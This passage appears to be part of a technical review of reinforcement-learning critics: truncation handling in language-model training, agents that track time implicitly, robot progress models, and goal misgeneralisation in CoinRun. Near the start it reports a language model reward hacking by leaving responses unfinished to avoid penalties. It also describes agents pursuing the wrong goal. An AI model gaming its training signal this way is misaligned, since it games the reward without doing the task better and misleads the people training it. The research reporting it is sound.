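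| Treatment of unfinished responses | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise as failures | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Mask, but count as 0 in the average | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Mask and leave out of the average | +0.400 | −0.600 | 0 |

Leaving unfinished responses out completely made finished responses more accurate, but the share of unfinished ones kept rising and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. regard this as reward hacking, in which the model raised its training signal without doing the task better. This may happen because, as the table shows, a wrong answer incurs a penalty but an unfinished response does not. Masking unfinished responses while still counting their zeros gave intermediate results.

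In tests with a 32K limit, the models from all three treatments had about the same accuracy on AIME problems, and the penalised model used fewer tokens. The penalty also didn't stop the model from improving later with a longer limit, so the final method used no masking.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares masking and penalties at four successive limits. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the penalty was better. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved after the 32K stage, including on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

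| Test | Masked, 32K at test time | Penalised, 32K at test time | Masked, 64K at test time | Penalised, 64K at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The model still benefited from a longer limit at test time despite the penalty, but most of the differences are small. The AIME 2024 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be due to chance.

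The two studies disagree about masking at 8K, and the share of unfinished responses doesn't explain why, since it was higher in the study that found no benefit. Why responses hit the limit may matter more. *Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for language models, also finds that masking helps at 8K but much less at 20K. Many of the unfinished responses at 8K contained reasonable but long arguments, while those at 20K were more often repetitive text that might never have ended. A score of 0 is probably about right for endless repetition but too low for a nearly complete argument.

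This suggests masking only the responses that might have succeeded. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tests such a rule on coding models. The rule masks a response that reaches the limit only if the response is not repetitive and has not already given an incorrect answer. Training was more stable than with either full masking or none, and final performance was higher. With full masking, performance rose quickly at first and then declined.

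### Bootstrapping an unfinished response

A critic can estimate how an unfinished response would have ended, so training can use information that masking would discard. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, does this with a version of PPO. The model writes up to 8K tokens per round, training updates the policy, and unfinished responses continue in the next round, up to 24K tokens in total.

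At each pause, the method assumes that one more token would not change the value. There is no reward before the final answer and no discounting, so the error at the cut-off is

0 + V(last state) − V(last state) = 0

This simpler form of bootstrapping reuses the last available estimate instead of evaluating the next state. With λ = 0.95, an error in that assumption has almost no effect more than 100 tokens back. The method can also leave the newest tokens out of the policy update, because their advantage estimates may be noisy.

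The critic learns only from finished responses and their actual rewards, so its errors don't feed back into its own targets. The resulting model scored 62 on AIME 2024, compared with 60 for the best of the five alternatives listed. Training took 60% less time to match ordinary PPO. The comparison is between complete training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

Because training treats the 8K cutoff as a pause, this critic estimates the probability that a response will reach a correct answer within 24K tokens. If training had scored every response unfinished at 8K as a failure, it would estimate the probability of a correct answer within 8K, and a promising but slow argument would have a low value.

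## How do agents track time without being given a clock?

A critic can depend on elapsed time even if its input contains no timer or step count. Anything that changes steadily over an episode can indicate roughly how many steps have passed.

| Source of timing | How it can indicate elapsed time |
|---|---|
| Recurrent state | The network carries activity from one step to the next, and this activity can rise, fall or repeat at a steady rate |
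| Stacked or stored frames | Empty slots show that the episode has just begun, and the filled ones hold a sample of what has happened since |
| Time stamps on memory | Each stored frame comes with the number of the step it was taken at |
| Distance travelled | An agent moving at a steady speed is in about the same place after the same number of steps |
| Posture or gaze | An agent that always makes the same movement is at the same point in it after the same number of steps |

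Distance and posture can act as clocks even for a network with no memory, as long as the agent follows the same routine each time. This is an example of the policy confounding described earlier.

### Counters, rhythms and movements

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. Two flashes appear on a screen, between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart, and the agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target. One agent had an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and another had no memory.

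The LSTM agent became almost perfectly accurate, even for intervals it had not seen in training. Its internal activity rose steadily between the flashes and fell back after the second one, so it worked like a counter. The memory-free agent also learned the task, though less accurately. After the first flash its gaze moved along a fixed path, and after the second it switched to another path that led to the target. A longer interval took the gaze further along the first path, so the time elapsed was recorded outside the network, in the gaze's position on the screen.

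A recurrent network can also keep a rhythm. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), an LSTM agent watched a video and had to choose a particular action on every fourth frame. The strongest pattern in its internal activity repeated every four steps. The agent still performed the task when the video was blank, so it didn't need visual cues. The analysis covered the network that chose the actions, but not the separate value network.

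Agents may learn to track time even when the task doesn't require it. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained agents to put an onion in an oven, wait for a hidden timer and deliver the soup. Checking the oven early carried no penalty, so an agent could keep checking until the soup was ready. The memory-free network did roughly this, starting almost immediately. The larger recurrent networks usually waited before checking, and waited longer when the cooking time was longer.

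### Learning to predict value can create a clock

The most relevant evidence about critics comes from *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023). In one of its tasks, a stimulus appears on the left or right, and after a delay the agent must choose the opposite side. The policy only needs to store the side, but the critic needs to track time because the reward's discounted value rises as the reward gets closer.

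Lin and colleagues gave some agents separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value. During the delay, activity ramped up or down in many units of the value network but in almost none of the policy network's units. The policy network's activity differed depending on whether the stimulus had appeared on the left or the right, while the value network's activity was nearly the same in both cases. Each network kept the information its own output required, which closely matches the policy-value asymmetry.

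Many of the agents with separate networks failed to learn the task, so these results come only from those that succeeded. Also, even if a network's activity contains information about time, the network may not use it. Even before training, nearly every unit varied reliably enough with time to count as a "time cell", although none ramped. In agents with a single network for both outputs, disabling time cells or ramping units reduced performance no more than disabling randomly chosen units.

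Lin and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent could move around a triangular arena during the delay. The network's activity still varied with time, but it carried significant information only about location. The activity may therefore have varied with time because the agent tended to be in certain places at certain times.

### A memory advantage that was mostly a clock

A hidden clock can make an agent appear to remember more than it does. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, studied this in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds. The agent must find and pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 grid, but sees only the 5 × 5 area in front of it. Training stops each episode after 32 steps. Picking up the ball at step t ends the episode with a reward of

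1 − 0.9t/32

and failing to pick it up earns nothing.

In the first experiment, agents with an LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes, compared with 58.9% for agents without memory. The LSTM agents did better on 29 of the 30 random seeds and tied on the other. Remembering the scene may not explain this difference, because the LSTM network was also almost four times larger and could count steps.

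A second experiment, with longer training and 64 new test maps, distinguished between these explanations. Some networks received the current step number as an extra input. The table shows success rates averaged over 10 or 20 seeds.

| Network | Approximate parameters | Without step number | With step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,400 | 95.0% | Not tested |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | 11,400 | 67.0% | 91.5% |
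| Large memory-free network | 11,400 | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Small memory-free network | 2,900 | 61.9% | 90.7% |
| Memory-free network with the last four frames | 11,400 | Not tested | 74.2% |

When given the step number, a memory-free network the same size as the LSTM came within 3.3 points of it. The remaining difference is probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.0 points, but it is much smaller than the 15-point threshold for a memory advantage that Reveron-Fonseca set in advance. Erasing the LSTM's state lowered its performance by 28 points, and adding the step number restored about 24 of them. Network size accounted for 9% of the 34-point gap between the small memory-free network and the LSTM on the shared seeds, the step number for 78%, and everything else for 13%.

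The four-frame network did worse than networks that had the same clock but saw only the current frame. It may have needed more training, since only half of its runs met the study's standard for learning the task. Reveron-Fonseca added three of the comparisons after seeing earlier results: the large network without a clock, the erased LSTM with a clock, and the small network with a clock. These ran on ten seeds each, so their exact effect sizes are less certain than the main result.

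Reveron-Fonseca also tested whether the LSTM's internal state encodes the step number, using a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe explained 84% of the variation in the step number after training. Even before training it explained 52%, because a recurrent state drifts as inputs arrive, and training increased the figure on 19 of the 20 seeds. The probe could not recover the step number from the current observation, and it explained only 4% of the variation when the state was erased at every step.

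### Why the critic needs the time even with correct bootstrapping

The training code treated the 32-step limit as a truncation and bootstrapped from the last observation. That prevents the cut-off from looking like a real ending, but the reward for finding the ball still depends on the step number.

Suppose the ball is directly in front of the agent, which picks it up on its next move. The reward is 0.89 if this happens at step 4 and 0.21 if it happens at step 28. The two views can be identical. If both cases are equally common, a critic without a clock does best by outputting their average, 0.55. The late pickup then has an estimated advantage of

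0.21 − 0.55 = −0.34

so that example teaches the policy not to pick up the ball, although doing so was the best action available. The early pickup has an advantage of +0.34 and looks better than it should. These errors cancel on average, but they make each small batch of training data noisier.

Bootstrapping can add another error. If the ball is in view when the episode is cut off, the time-blind critic still outputs 0.55 for the last observation, even though a pickup at step 33 would have earned only 0.07 if the episode had continued under the same formula. The target for the previous step is therefore too high, because the critic's estimate doesn't fall as the available reward shrinks.

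Reveron-Fonseca likewise suggests that mixing early and late values degrades the critic and therefore the policy. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the policy and critic shared the layers that received the clock, so the clock may have helped the policy directly. For example, a memory-free agent must use the same action probabilities every time it sees the same wall, whereas one with a clock could turn for the first few steps and then start walking. Giving the clock only to the critic would help separate these effects, as would using a reward that doesn't shrink. The study also used one small task, one training algorithm and very small networks, so the share due to the clock may differ elsewhere.

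### Robots that count a pause as progress

Stored frames and time stamps can create a similar dependence in much larger networks. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations and have no critic, so the experiments measure how the policies track progress, not how they predict value.

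In the simulated task PickXtimes, a robot must pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it must carry the cube back and forth between two targets. The scene looks much the same before each repetition, so the robot needs a memory of what it has done. The main policy's memory holds 32 frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far, each with a time stamp.

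The demonstrations proceed at a steady pace, so the time stamps are very informative. Zhang and An guessed the number of completed repetitions from elapsed time alone, choosing the number most common at that time in other demonstrations. They were right 89% of the time in PickXtimes and 80% in SwingXtimes, about twice as often as if they had always guessed the most common number overall. Elapsed time was similarly informative in regular demonstrations from two real-robot datasets.

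They then made the robot stand still for five seconds, twice per episode. The pauses changed nothing that mattered to the task, but successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 in PickXtimes and from 44 to 10 in SwingXtimes. Nearly all the failures happened because the robot pressed the button too early. Most episodes that required only one repetition still succeeded, but all 69 that required more failed.

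In a control condition, the robot paused in the same way, but the frames from the pause did not enter its memory and the time stamps did not advance. Successes returned to 45 and 47, so the pause itself had not caused the drop.

Zhang and An changed the time stamps without any pause. As expected, when they multiplied them by 1.5, successes in PickXtimes fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When they halved the time stamps, the robot made extra repetitions instead. The effect was weaker in SwingXtimes.

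The policy might also have counted the pauses as one extra repetition, however long they lasted. A test of a retrained policy, with two 15-second pauses in episodes that required at least three repetitions, helped to rule this out. A policy that counted the pauses this way would press the button one repetition early, so the number completed would depend on the number required. Instead, 34 of 36 early presses came after no more than one repetition, as expected if the policy used total elapsed time. All 29 early presses in a separate set of episodes fitted the same pattern.

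### Removing the time stamps is not enough

Zhang and An next trained two policies that differed only in whether their memories included time stamps. The table gives successes out of 50.

| Policy | Task | No pause | Pause stored in memory | Pause hidden from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time stamps | PickXtimes | 41 | 17 | 38 |
| With time stamps | SwingXtimes | 48 | 10 | 38 |
| Without time stamps | PickXtimes | 42 | 21 | 44 |
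| Without time stamps | SwingXtimes | 47 | 14 | 46 |

The policy without time stamps counted just as well and ignored changes to the stamps, but pauses still caused many failures. The reason is that a memory sampled evenly over time gives some of its slots to the pause. If an episode contains 450 steps of work and two pauses of 100 steps each, the pauses take up

32 × 200/650 ≈ 10

of the 32 slots. Adding blocks of identical frames to the memory also caused failures, even when the robot had not paused. Filling the same slots with copies of frames that showed real work did not. It remains unclear which feature of the uneventful frames the policy uses.

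Other memory designs failed in different ways. One stored parts of the image that had changed, so it recorded little during a motionless pause but much more during a wrist movement that achieved nothing. In PickXtimes, long pauses reduced its successes from 39 to 30, while the wrist movements reduced them to 21. The wrist movements had almost no effect on two memories that recorded completed sub-goals.

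But the way a memory selects frames doesn't fully explain how pauses affect a policy. Two independently developed policies both added to their memories at every step, yet pauses reduced one policy's successes in PickXtimes from 50 to 7 and the other's only from 50 to 47.

### Pause training and event-based memory

Zhang and An added pauses to the demonstrations so that elapsed time no longer predicted progress, but the policy became worse at counting, even in tests without pauses. Pauses no longer reduced its success in PickXtimes, but only because its success was already low. In SwingXtimes, training with pauses gave no improvement over ordinary retraining. The policy may have relied on time to count and failed to learn a good replacement.

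Changing the memory worked better. Zhang and An collapsed a stretch of an episode into one frame if the robot returned to an earlier position, nothing else in the scene had changed, and the robot had not made or broken contact with anything. They also collapsed long periods of stillness and renumbered the remaining frames, so that the memory advanced with events instead of time. This recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining. For example, in SwingXtimes, successes when the robot grasped at empty air rose from 13 to 43 out of 50.

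The method depends on simulator information that a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. It can also discard real work, because a completed repetition may return the scene to an earlier state. It recovered little of the loss caused by many short, randomly timed stops. If a task requires waiting for a set time, removing the pause removes information the robot needs.

### Progress models that guess from frame order

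Robot researchers also build models that estimate progress from video, often to provide rewards or value estimates for training. These are closer to critics than the memory policies are, but their training targets can make time an even easier shortcut. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, define the value of frame t in an expert video of T frames as

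V = t/T

A model could score perfectly on a 30-frame expert video by outputting 1/30, 2/30, 3/30 and so on without using the images. It would give the same rising values to a video in which the robot dropped everything. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the assumption that achievement advances with time holds for successful demonstrations.

Ma and colleagues found this pattern in a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that processes images and text. When given video frames in order, it tended to predict steady progress whatever happened in the video. Their method, Generative Value Learning, shuffles the frames before the model estimates how complete the task is in each. It shows the model the first frame separately as a reference, because many videos would look plausible in reverse.

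They then measured how well the predicted values matched the original frame order. Without shuffling, successful and failed attempts had similar score distributions. With shuffling, failed attempts tended to score lower, and a simple threshold on the score classified attempts as successes or failures with 71% accuracy. Shuffling prevents the model from relying on the order in which it sees the frames, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, the median correlation with the true order was only 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the model first saw one solved example.

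In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how many seconds remain until a task is complete. They tested whether its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no overall agreement.

| Training method | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.704 |
| Without shuffling the frames | 0.159 |
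| With evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without isolating the predictions from each other | 0.611 |

If the frames are evenly spaced, say five seconds apart, the correct values might be 35, 30, 25 and so on, so the model can continue the sequence without examining each image. Random spacing prevents this. Isolating the predictions during training prevents the network from using its internal results for one frame's value to extrapolate the next.

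*ReWiND* (2025) describes another way to weaken the link between frame position and progress. It applies a rewind to 80% of its training videos and marks only the first frame's position. This may not be enough for unfamiliar robots and settings, as ReWiND scored just 0.014 on the test used by Huang and colleagues.

Common measures of quality can hide the problem. *ProgressFlip* (2026) compares progress models on how well their outputs follow frame order and how well they detect local failures. The table shows simulation results for models trained on the same tasks. A failure-detection score of 50 is no better than guessing.

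| Model | Frame order | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 99.5 | 56.0 |
| TimeRewarder | 97.3 | 51.7 |
| SARM | 93.8 | 45.7 |
| STEAM | 99.7 | 51.8 |
| ProgressFlip | 99.7 | 65.3 |

STEAM and ProgressFlip have the same frame-order score, although ProgressFlip is noticeably better at detecting failures. Its own score of 65.3 is still modest.

Some models respond to a lack of progress. In examples from *Robometer* (2026), predicted progress levels off or oscillates when the robot stalls, and falls sharply when the robot spills or drops something. But in an example chosen by Huang and colleagues, Robometer's output stayed relatively flat while the robot undid some of its progress, whereas RynnValue's estimate fell sharply.

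## What happens to a value reading when the cue changes at deployment?

A trained critic is a fixed function of its input. If it depends on a clock or a score and that cue changes at deployment, the critic still gives the output that was correct for the displayed number during training. The error depends on how the change affects the relationship between that number and future reward.

### A critic that depends only on the timer

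Suppose every training level takes 50 steps to finish, and finishing earns 10, the only reward. The discount factor is 0.99, and a timer on the screen counts the steps taken. If t is the number on the timer, a critic can predict the return perfectly without using anything else on the screen:

V(t) = 10 × 0.99⁵⁰⁻ᵗ

The output starts at 6.05 and reaches 10 at the goal. The table shows what the same formula gives after three changes to the game.

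| Situation | Timer | Steps to the reward | Reading | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a level twice as long | 0 | 100 | 6.05 | 3.66 | +2.39 |
| Just after a 20-step pause at the midpoint | 45 | 25 | 9.51 | 7.78 | +1.73 |
| Timer reset to zero five steps from the goal | 0 | 5 | 6.05 | 9.51 | −3.46 |

The same reading of 6.05 is too high in the first row and too low in the last, so an observer couldn't correct it without knowing what had changed.

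In the longer level, the error grows as the agent plays. By step 50 the reading has reached 10, but the goal is still 50 steps away and the true value is 6.05. After that, the timer shows numbers that never occurred in training. The formula would give 11.1 at step 60, which is impossible because the agent can't earn more than 10. A real network could output almost anything, although an impossible reading would at least make the problem easy to notice.

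### Which way the error goes

Whether the reading is too high or too low depends partly on whether value rose or fell with the cue during training. In the timer example, value rises over the episode because the only reward comes at the end, so resetting the displayed timer makes the reading too low. In the earlier ten-level game, value fell as the score rose, so resetting the displayed score makes the reading too high.

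The next table shows which way the value reading is expected to move after each of five cue changes. These predictions apply when rewards are positive, the critic relies mainly on the changed cue and the agent plays as before. For the last two rows, training must also have treated the old time limit as a real ending.

| Change | One reward at the end | Rewards throughout the episode | When the direction is unpredictable |
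|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | Unknown | Unknown | Always, unless someone measures how the network responds to the blank area |
| Score reset to zero | Too low | Too high | When the sudden jump itself disturbs the network |
| Timer stopped | Increasingly too low | Increasingly too high | When the network also responds to the lack of movement in the digits |
| Limit lengthened | Too low if the agent used to run out of time, otherwise little error | Too low for most of the episode | When the timer shows numbers outside the training range |
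| Limit removed | Too low if the agent used to run out of time, otherwise little error | Too low | When the timer passes the old limit |

The effect of hiding the score is the hardest to predict because a blank area doesn't correspond to any score. The network might respond as it would to a score of zero, an average score, or in some other way. Critics may also combine several cues, so if the timer resets while the scenery still shows the end of the level, the reading may fall less than it would if the critic relied on the timer alone.

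When the time limit is longer at deployment than in training, the effect on the critic's predictions depends on whether the timer counts up or down. If the limit changes from 100 steps to 200, a countdown starts outside the training range but becomes reliable again once it reaches 100, provided nothing else about the task has changed. A timer that counts up shows numbers seen in training for the first 100 steps, but the critic's predictions are wrong during those steps.

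A critic that doesn't observe the time limit can both underestimate and overestimate value within one episode. In the earlier task with a constant reward of 1 and a hidden 100-step limit, one-step bootstrapping produced a flat estimate of 50.3. If the limit doubles, the true value at the start becomes 86.6, and the estimate is too low until about 70 steps remain, then too high. If the limit disappears, the estimate is always too low. With a reward of −1 per step, the errors change sign, so the critic would overestimate the value of an episode that never ends.

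### Why play can stay good while the reading is wrong

An actor-critic agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, point out that the agent can therefore take actions that the critic rates poorly. Removing the value output after training would not change what the agent does.

Even when a program does use the critic, a constant error mostly cancels out. Suppose every output is too high by the same amount, b. The one-step error becomes

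r + γ(V(next state) + b) − (V(current state) + b) = old error − (1 − γ)b

With γ = 0.99, an offset of 3 changes the one-step error by only 0.03. The change is the same for every action that continues the episode, so the ranking of those actions stays the same. For actions that end the episode, the error changes by the full 3 because their target contains no next value. This makes finishing look 2.97 worse relative to continuing.

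The timer-based critic's error isn't constant, but it is even harder to detect this way. If the output is too high by e now and by e′ at the next step, the one-step error changes by

γe′ − e

The temporal-difference error is zero whenever the overestimate grows by a factor of 1/γ, or about 1%, per step. The overestimate in the longer level grows at exactly this rate, so for the first 50 steps the critic's outputs are consistent with each other and with the rewards received, although each is 65% too high.

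Small training errors are weak evidence that a reading is accurate. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related argument that when almost all of a task's rewards are near zero, the critic's loss tends towards zero however inaccurate the critic is.

### When the error affects what the agent does

Some programs plan by simulating several sequences of actions and using a critic to rate where each one leads. Suppose such a program is at step 25 of an ordinary 50-step level and compares ten steps of progress with ten steps of standing still. The true values afterwards are 8.60 and 7.78. The timer shows 35 in both cases, so the timer-based critic outputs 8.60 for both, and its ratings don't favor moving. The error doesn't cancel in this comparison because it affects only the rating for standing still.

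The same problem can arise when a critic chooses among candidates proposed by a policy. Huang and colleagues used their value model this way to select short sequences of robot actions, which raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 80.0% without further training of the policy or the value model. If the value model relied on a misleading cue, its choices could also make the robot perform worse. A deep Q-network has the same risk because it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

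A wrong value also matters when training continues. If the value is too high, good actions look worse than expected and training discourages them, as Liu and colleagues showed for critics that can't tell levels apart.

A moved cue creates a similar mismatch. At the start of the longer level, the timer-based critic outputs 6.05, so a good run with a discounted return of 3.66 falls 2.39 short of the estimate. If training uses full returns, this adds noise but no bias, and the critic soon begins to correct its estimate. Correction is slower with one-step bootstrapping because the one-step errors are zero until the timer passes 50 without a reward, and the correction then has to spread backwards from there.

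Some evidence from robotics suggests that a learned critic can make a policy less robust. In an experiment in *WCM* (2026), a robot policy's performance in unfamiliar conditions improved and then declined during training. With the critic's output fixed at zero, the policy performed better in those conditions when compared at a similar level of performance in familiar ones. *WCM* suggests that the critic may have overfitted. The experiment removed the whole critic, so it doesn't show which cues were responsible.

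### A rising value may only reflect elapsed time

Suppose the agent in the timer example gets permanently stuck behind a crate at step 25. Its true value is then zero, but over the next 24 steps the reading climbs from 7.78 to 9.90, just as it would if the agent were approaching the goal. The one-step errors stay at zero throughout. If the reading then levels off at 10, each error is only −0.1, which would be easy to miss in a noisy task.

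Training data may contain few examples that discourage a policy from judging progress by time. Zhang and An, whose robots finished early after pauses, note that their demonstrations contain almost no idle stretches, so imitation learning never penalises a policy for relying on time.

*UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines the t/T progress labels described earlier, which rise steadily whatever the robot does. In one example, a robot smooths a piece of clothing, then loses its grip and wrinkles it again, while the label keeps rising.

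Zhao and colleagues estimated progress by finding similar-looking frames in other demonstrations and averaging their labels. In 150 cloth-folding episodes, the new estimate fell noticeably over the next 1.7 seconds or so for 13.4% of frames, yet its correlation with the original time-based labels was 0.98. A very high correlation with time can therefore hide many moments when the task is going backwards. The correlation is high partly because the method averages only labels close to the original one. The study also had no direct measurement of true progress to compare with the original labels or the new estimate.

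*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates time from progress by playing a successful robot video forwards and then backwards. Time keeps advancing, but the robot appears to undo its work, so the estimate should rise and then fall. The table shows how well the order of the estimates matched the order of progress. A score of 100 is perfect, and the score for the second test is the average of its two halves.

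| Source of the estimates | Forwards only | Forwards, then backwards |
|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 |
| RynnValue-4B | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 |

TOPReward uses the probability that a vision-language model would answer "True" when asked whether the task is complete. If it did as well in the forward half of the second test as in the first, it must have scored about −43 in the backward half. That would mean its estimates tended to keep rising while the robot appeared to undo the task. The video had no written timestamps, so the model must have relied on something else, perhaps the length of the video or the order of its frames.

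The other three models clearly did more than track time, but they could still miss failures. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, followed the reversed videos almost perfectly, yet its estimate fell in only 48.4% of cases where a robot tried and failed to correct a mistake.

Other learned values also respond to setbacks. Plots in *PF-RL* (2026) show a robot's estimated value levelling off or falling after a failed grasp, then rising once the robot recovers. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) plots a critic's output for one successful and one failed attempt at making tea, and the output stays lower in the failed one. Both papers present their plots as illustrations, so the plots don't show how often the values are misleading. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) proposes counting such cases with "value optimism", the share of failing action sequences that receive a value above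 0.5.

### What the CoinRun critic responded to when the coin moved

The most direct evidence about a reinforcement-learning critic comes from an experiment with a location cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun in which the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always beside a wall at the far right. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

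On 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's average output was much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no significant difference at any stage. The critic's output is high at the end wall even when an agent has skipped the coin and will receive no more reward if it stays there.

This critic had no memory and received one frame at a time, so it couldn't have been counting steps. Its output depended on what was visible in that frame. Much like the timer in the earlier example, the end wall was a visible sign that reward was usually close.

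Langosco and colleagues next made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. In the episode they plot, the critic's output peaked just before the wall, where the coin would normally have been. An agent trying to maximise that output would have stopped there or come back. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have identified neither the intended goal nor the one the agent pursued.

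Feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an output, gives less clear evidence. In Langosco and colleagues' attribution maps, the end wall was at least as prominent as the coin. But the sign of the effect was often hard to interpret. For example, dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. The researchers therefore used only the size of the effect, and they accept that the coin may still have had some influence.

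In an earlier account of the project, jbkjr and Langosco examined a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. On ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the agent's value output, but this positive attribution generally disappeared when they moved the coin. A single internal feature seemed to detect coins on ordinary levels, while on the altered levels several features responded to coins together with other objects.

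Jacob Hilton, who worked on the attribution tools, raised several caveats in a comment on the post. The published agent had trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun that displayed the agent's speed in the corner of the screen, so the test changed more than the coin's position. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the altered levels to choose which features to examine, and may have missed one that still responded to the coin. Lower attribution could mean either that the network detected the coin less strongly or that the coin now had less effect on the value.

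jbkjr and Langosco considered a plot of the value over one altered episode clearer than the attributions. The output may have responded to the coin, but it rose far more when the far wall came into view. The coin's positive attribution on ordinary levels was therefore a poor guide to what the critic would do once the coin and the wall were in different places.

### Few measurements, and few warning signs

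There is much less evidence about scores and timers, because the Sonic, Amidar and Seaquest experiments didn't record critics' predictions. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 record what a reinforcement-learning critic predicts after a cue has moved. Recent work on goal misgeneralisation addresses other questions. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses three gridworlds to test which training methods prevent agents from learning the wrong goal.

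*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) measures critics after a change in the type of problem rather than a change in cue. It compares a standard critic for language models with a new "generative" design, first on problems like those in training and then on less familiar mathematics and science questions. The generative critic's mean squared error was modestly lower than the standard critic's on familiar problems, but less than half as large on harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Tests on familiar problems alone would have missed most of this difference.

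A critic that outputs a range of possible returns might provide some warning. *FlowCritic* (2025) tests one in a toy task where each state is a point on a plane. The spread of its predictions, relative to their average, increased outside the region covered by training. This could help in the longer level once the timer passes 50. It would be less useful after a pause or reset, when the timer shows 45 or 0. Both numbers were common in training, so the spread would probably not increase if the critic ignores the rest of the screen.

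*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) argues that any change in how an environment behaves also changes the correct values, which guarantees that variance in the critic's estimates will reveal the change. But a change in the correct values doesn't by itself alter a trained critic's output. Several critics that all learned to use the timer would still give similar estimates after a pause, so the variance between them would stay low.

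In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved performance, but agents using methods based on their internal state asked for it only after they had made mistakes.

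## How can a value reading be tested for dependence on a score or clock?

Ordinary play can't reveal whether a critic depends on the score or clock, because the cue keeps its usual relationship with reward. An observer has to break that relationship and then compare the critic's output with the reward the agent goes on to collect. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the cue and the change expected at deployment.
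2. Measure how well the cue alone predicts the critic's output.
3. Hold the rest of the situation fixed, set the cue to several values and record the output for each.
4. Let the agent play on from each altered situation, and compare the output with the return it obtains.

The last step matters most, because a critic that responds to a timer is wrong only if its value estimate changes by a different amount than the true return.

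### From correlation to return

The observer should test the conditions that the expected change will produce. For example, if a timer will restart at every checkpoint, the observer should set it to low numbers late in a level. If the score display will disappear, the observer should remove it.

The observer can measure how well a timer predicts the critic's output by recording ordinary episodes, fitting a simple model that takes only the timer as input, and checking its predictions on other episodes. If the predictions are accurate, the timer is worth testing, but the critic may not depend on it. In the earlier ten-level game, for example, the displayed score perfectly predicts the outputs of both critics, though only one uses it. The critic may still depend on the timer if the predictions are poor, since it might use the timer only near the end of an episode.

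*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) illustrates how correlations can mislead. The researchers added irrelevant signals to six simulated control tasks. Some of these signals tracked progress through the episode but did not respond to the agent's actions. The researchers compared methods for identifying the inputs the agent could control. Methods that relied on passive correlations failed, and measuring sensitivity through gradients did not solve the problem. They propose randomising the agent's actions and seeing which inputs respond.

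Changing the cue while holding everything else fixed shows whether the critic responds to it. The observer should repeat this in many situations, because the response can depend on the rest of the scene. In 82% of the cases tested in the Crafter experiments by Naderi and colleagues, nearby water raised the critic's output most when the agent was low on both health and water. An observer who tested only healthy, well-supplied agents could have missed most of the effect.

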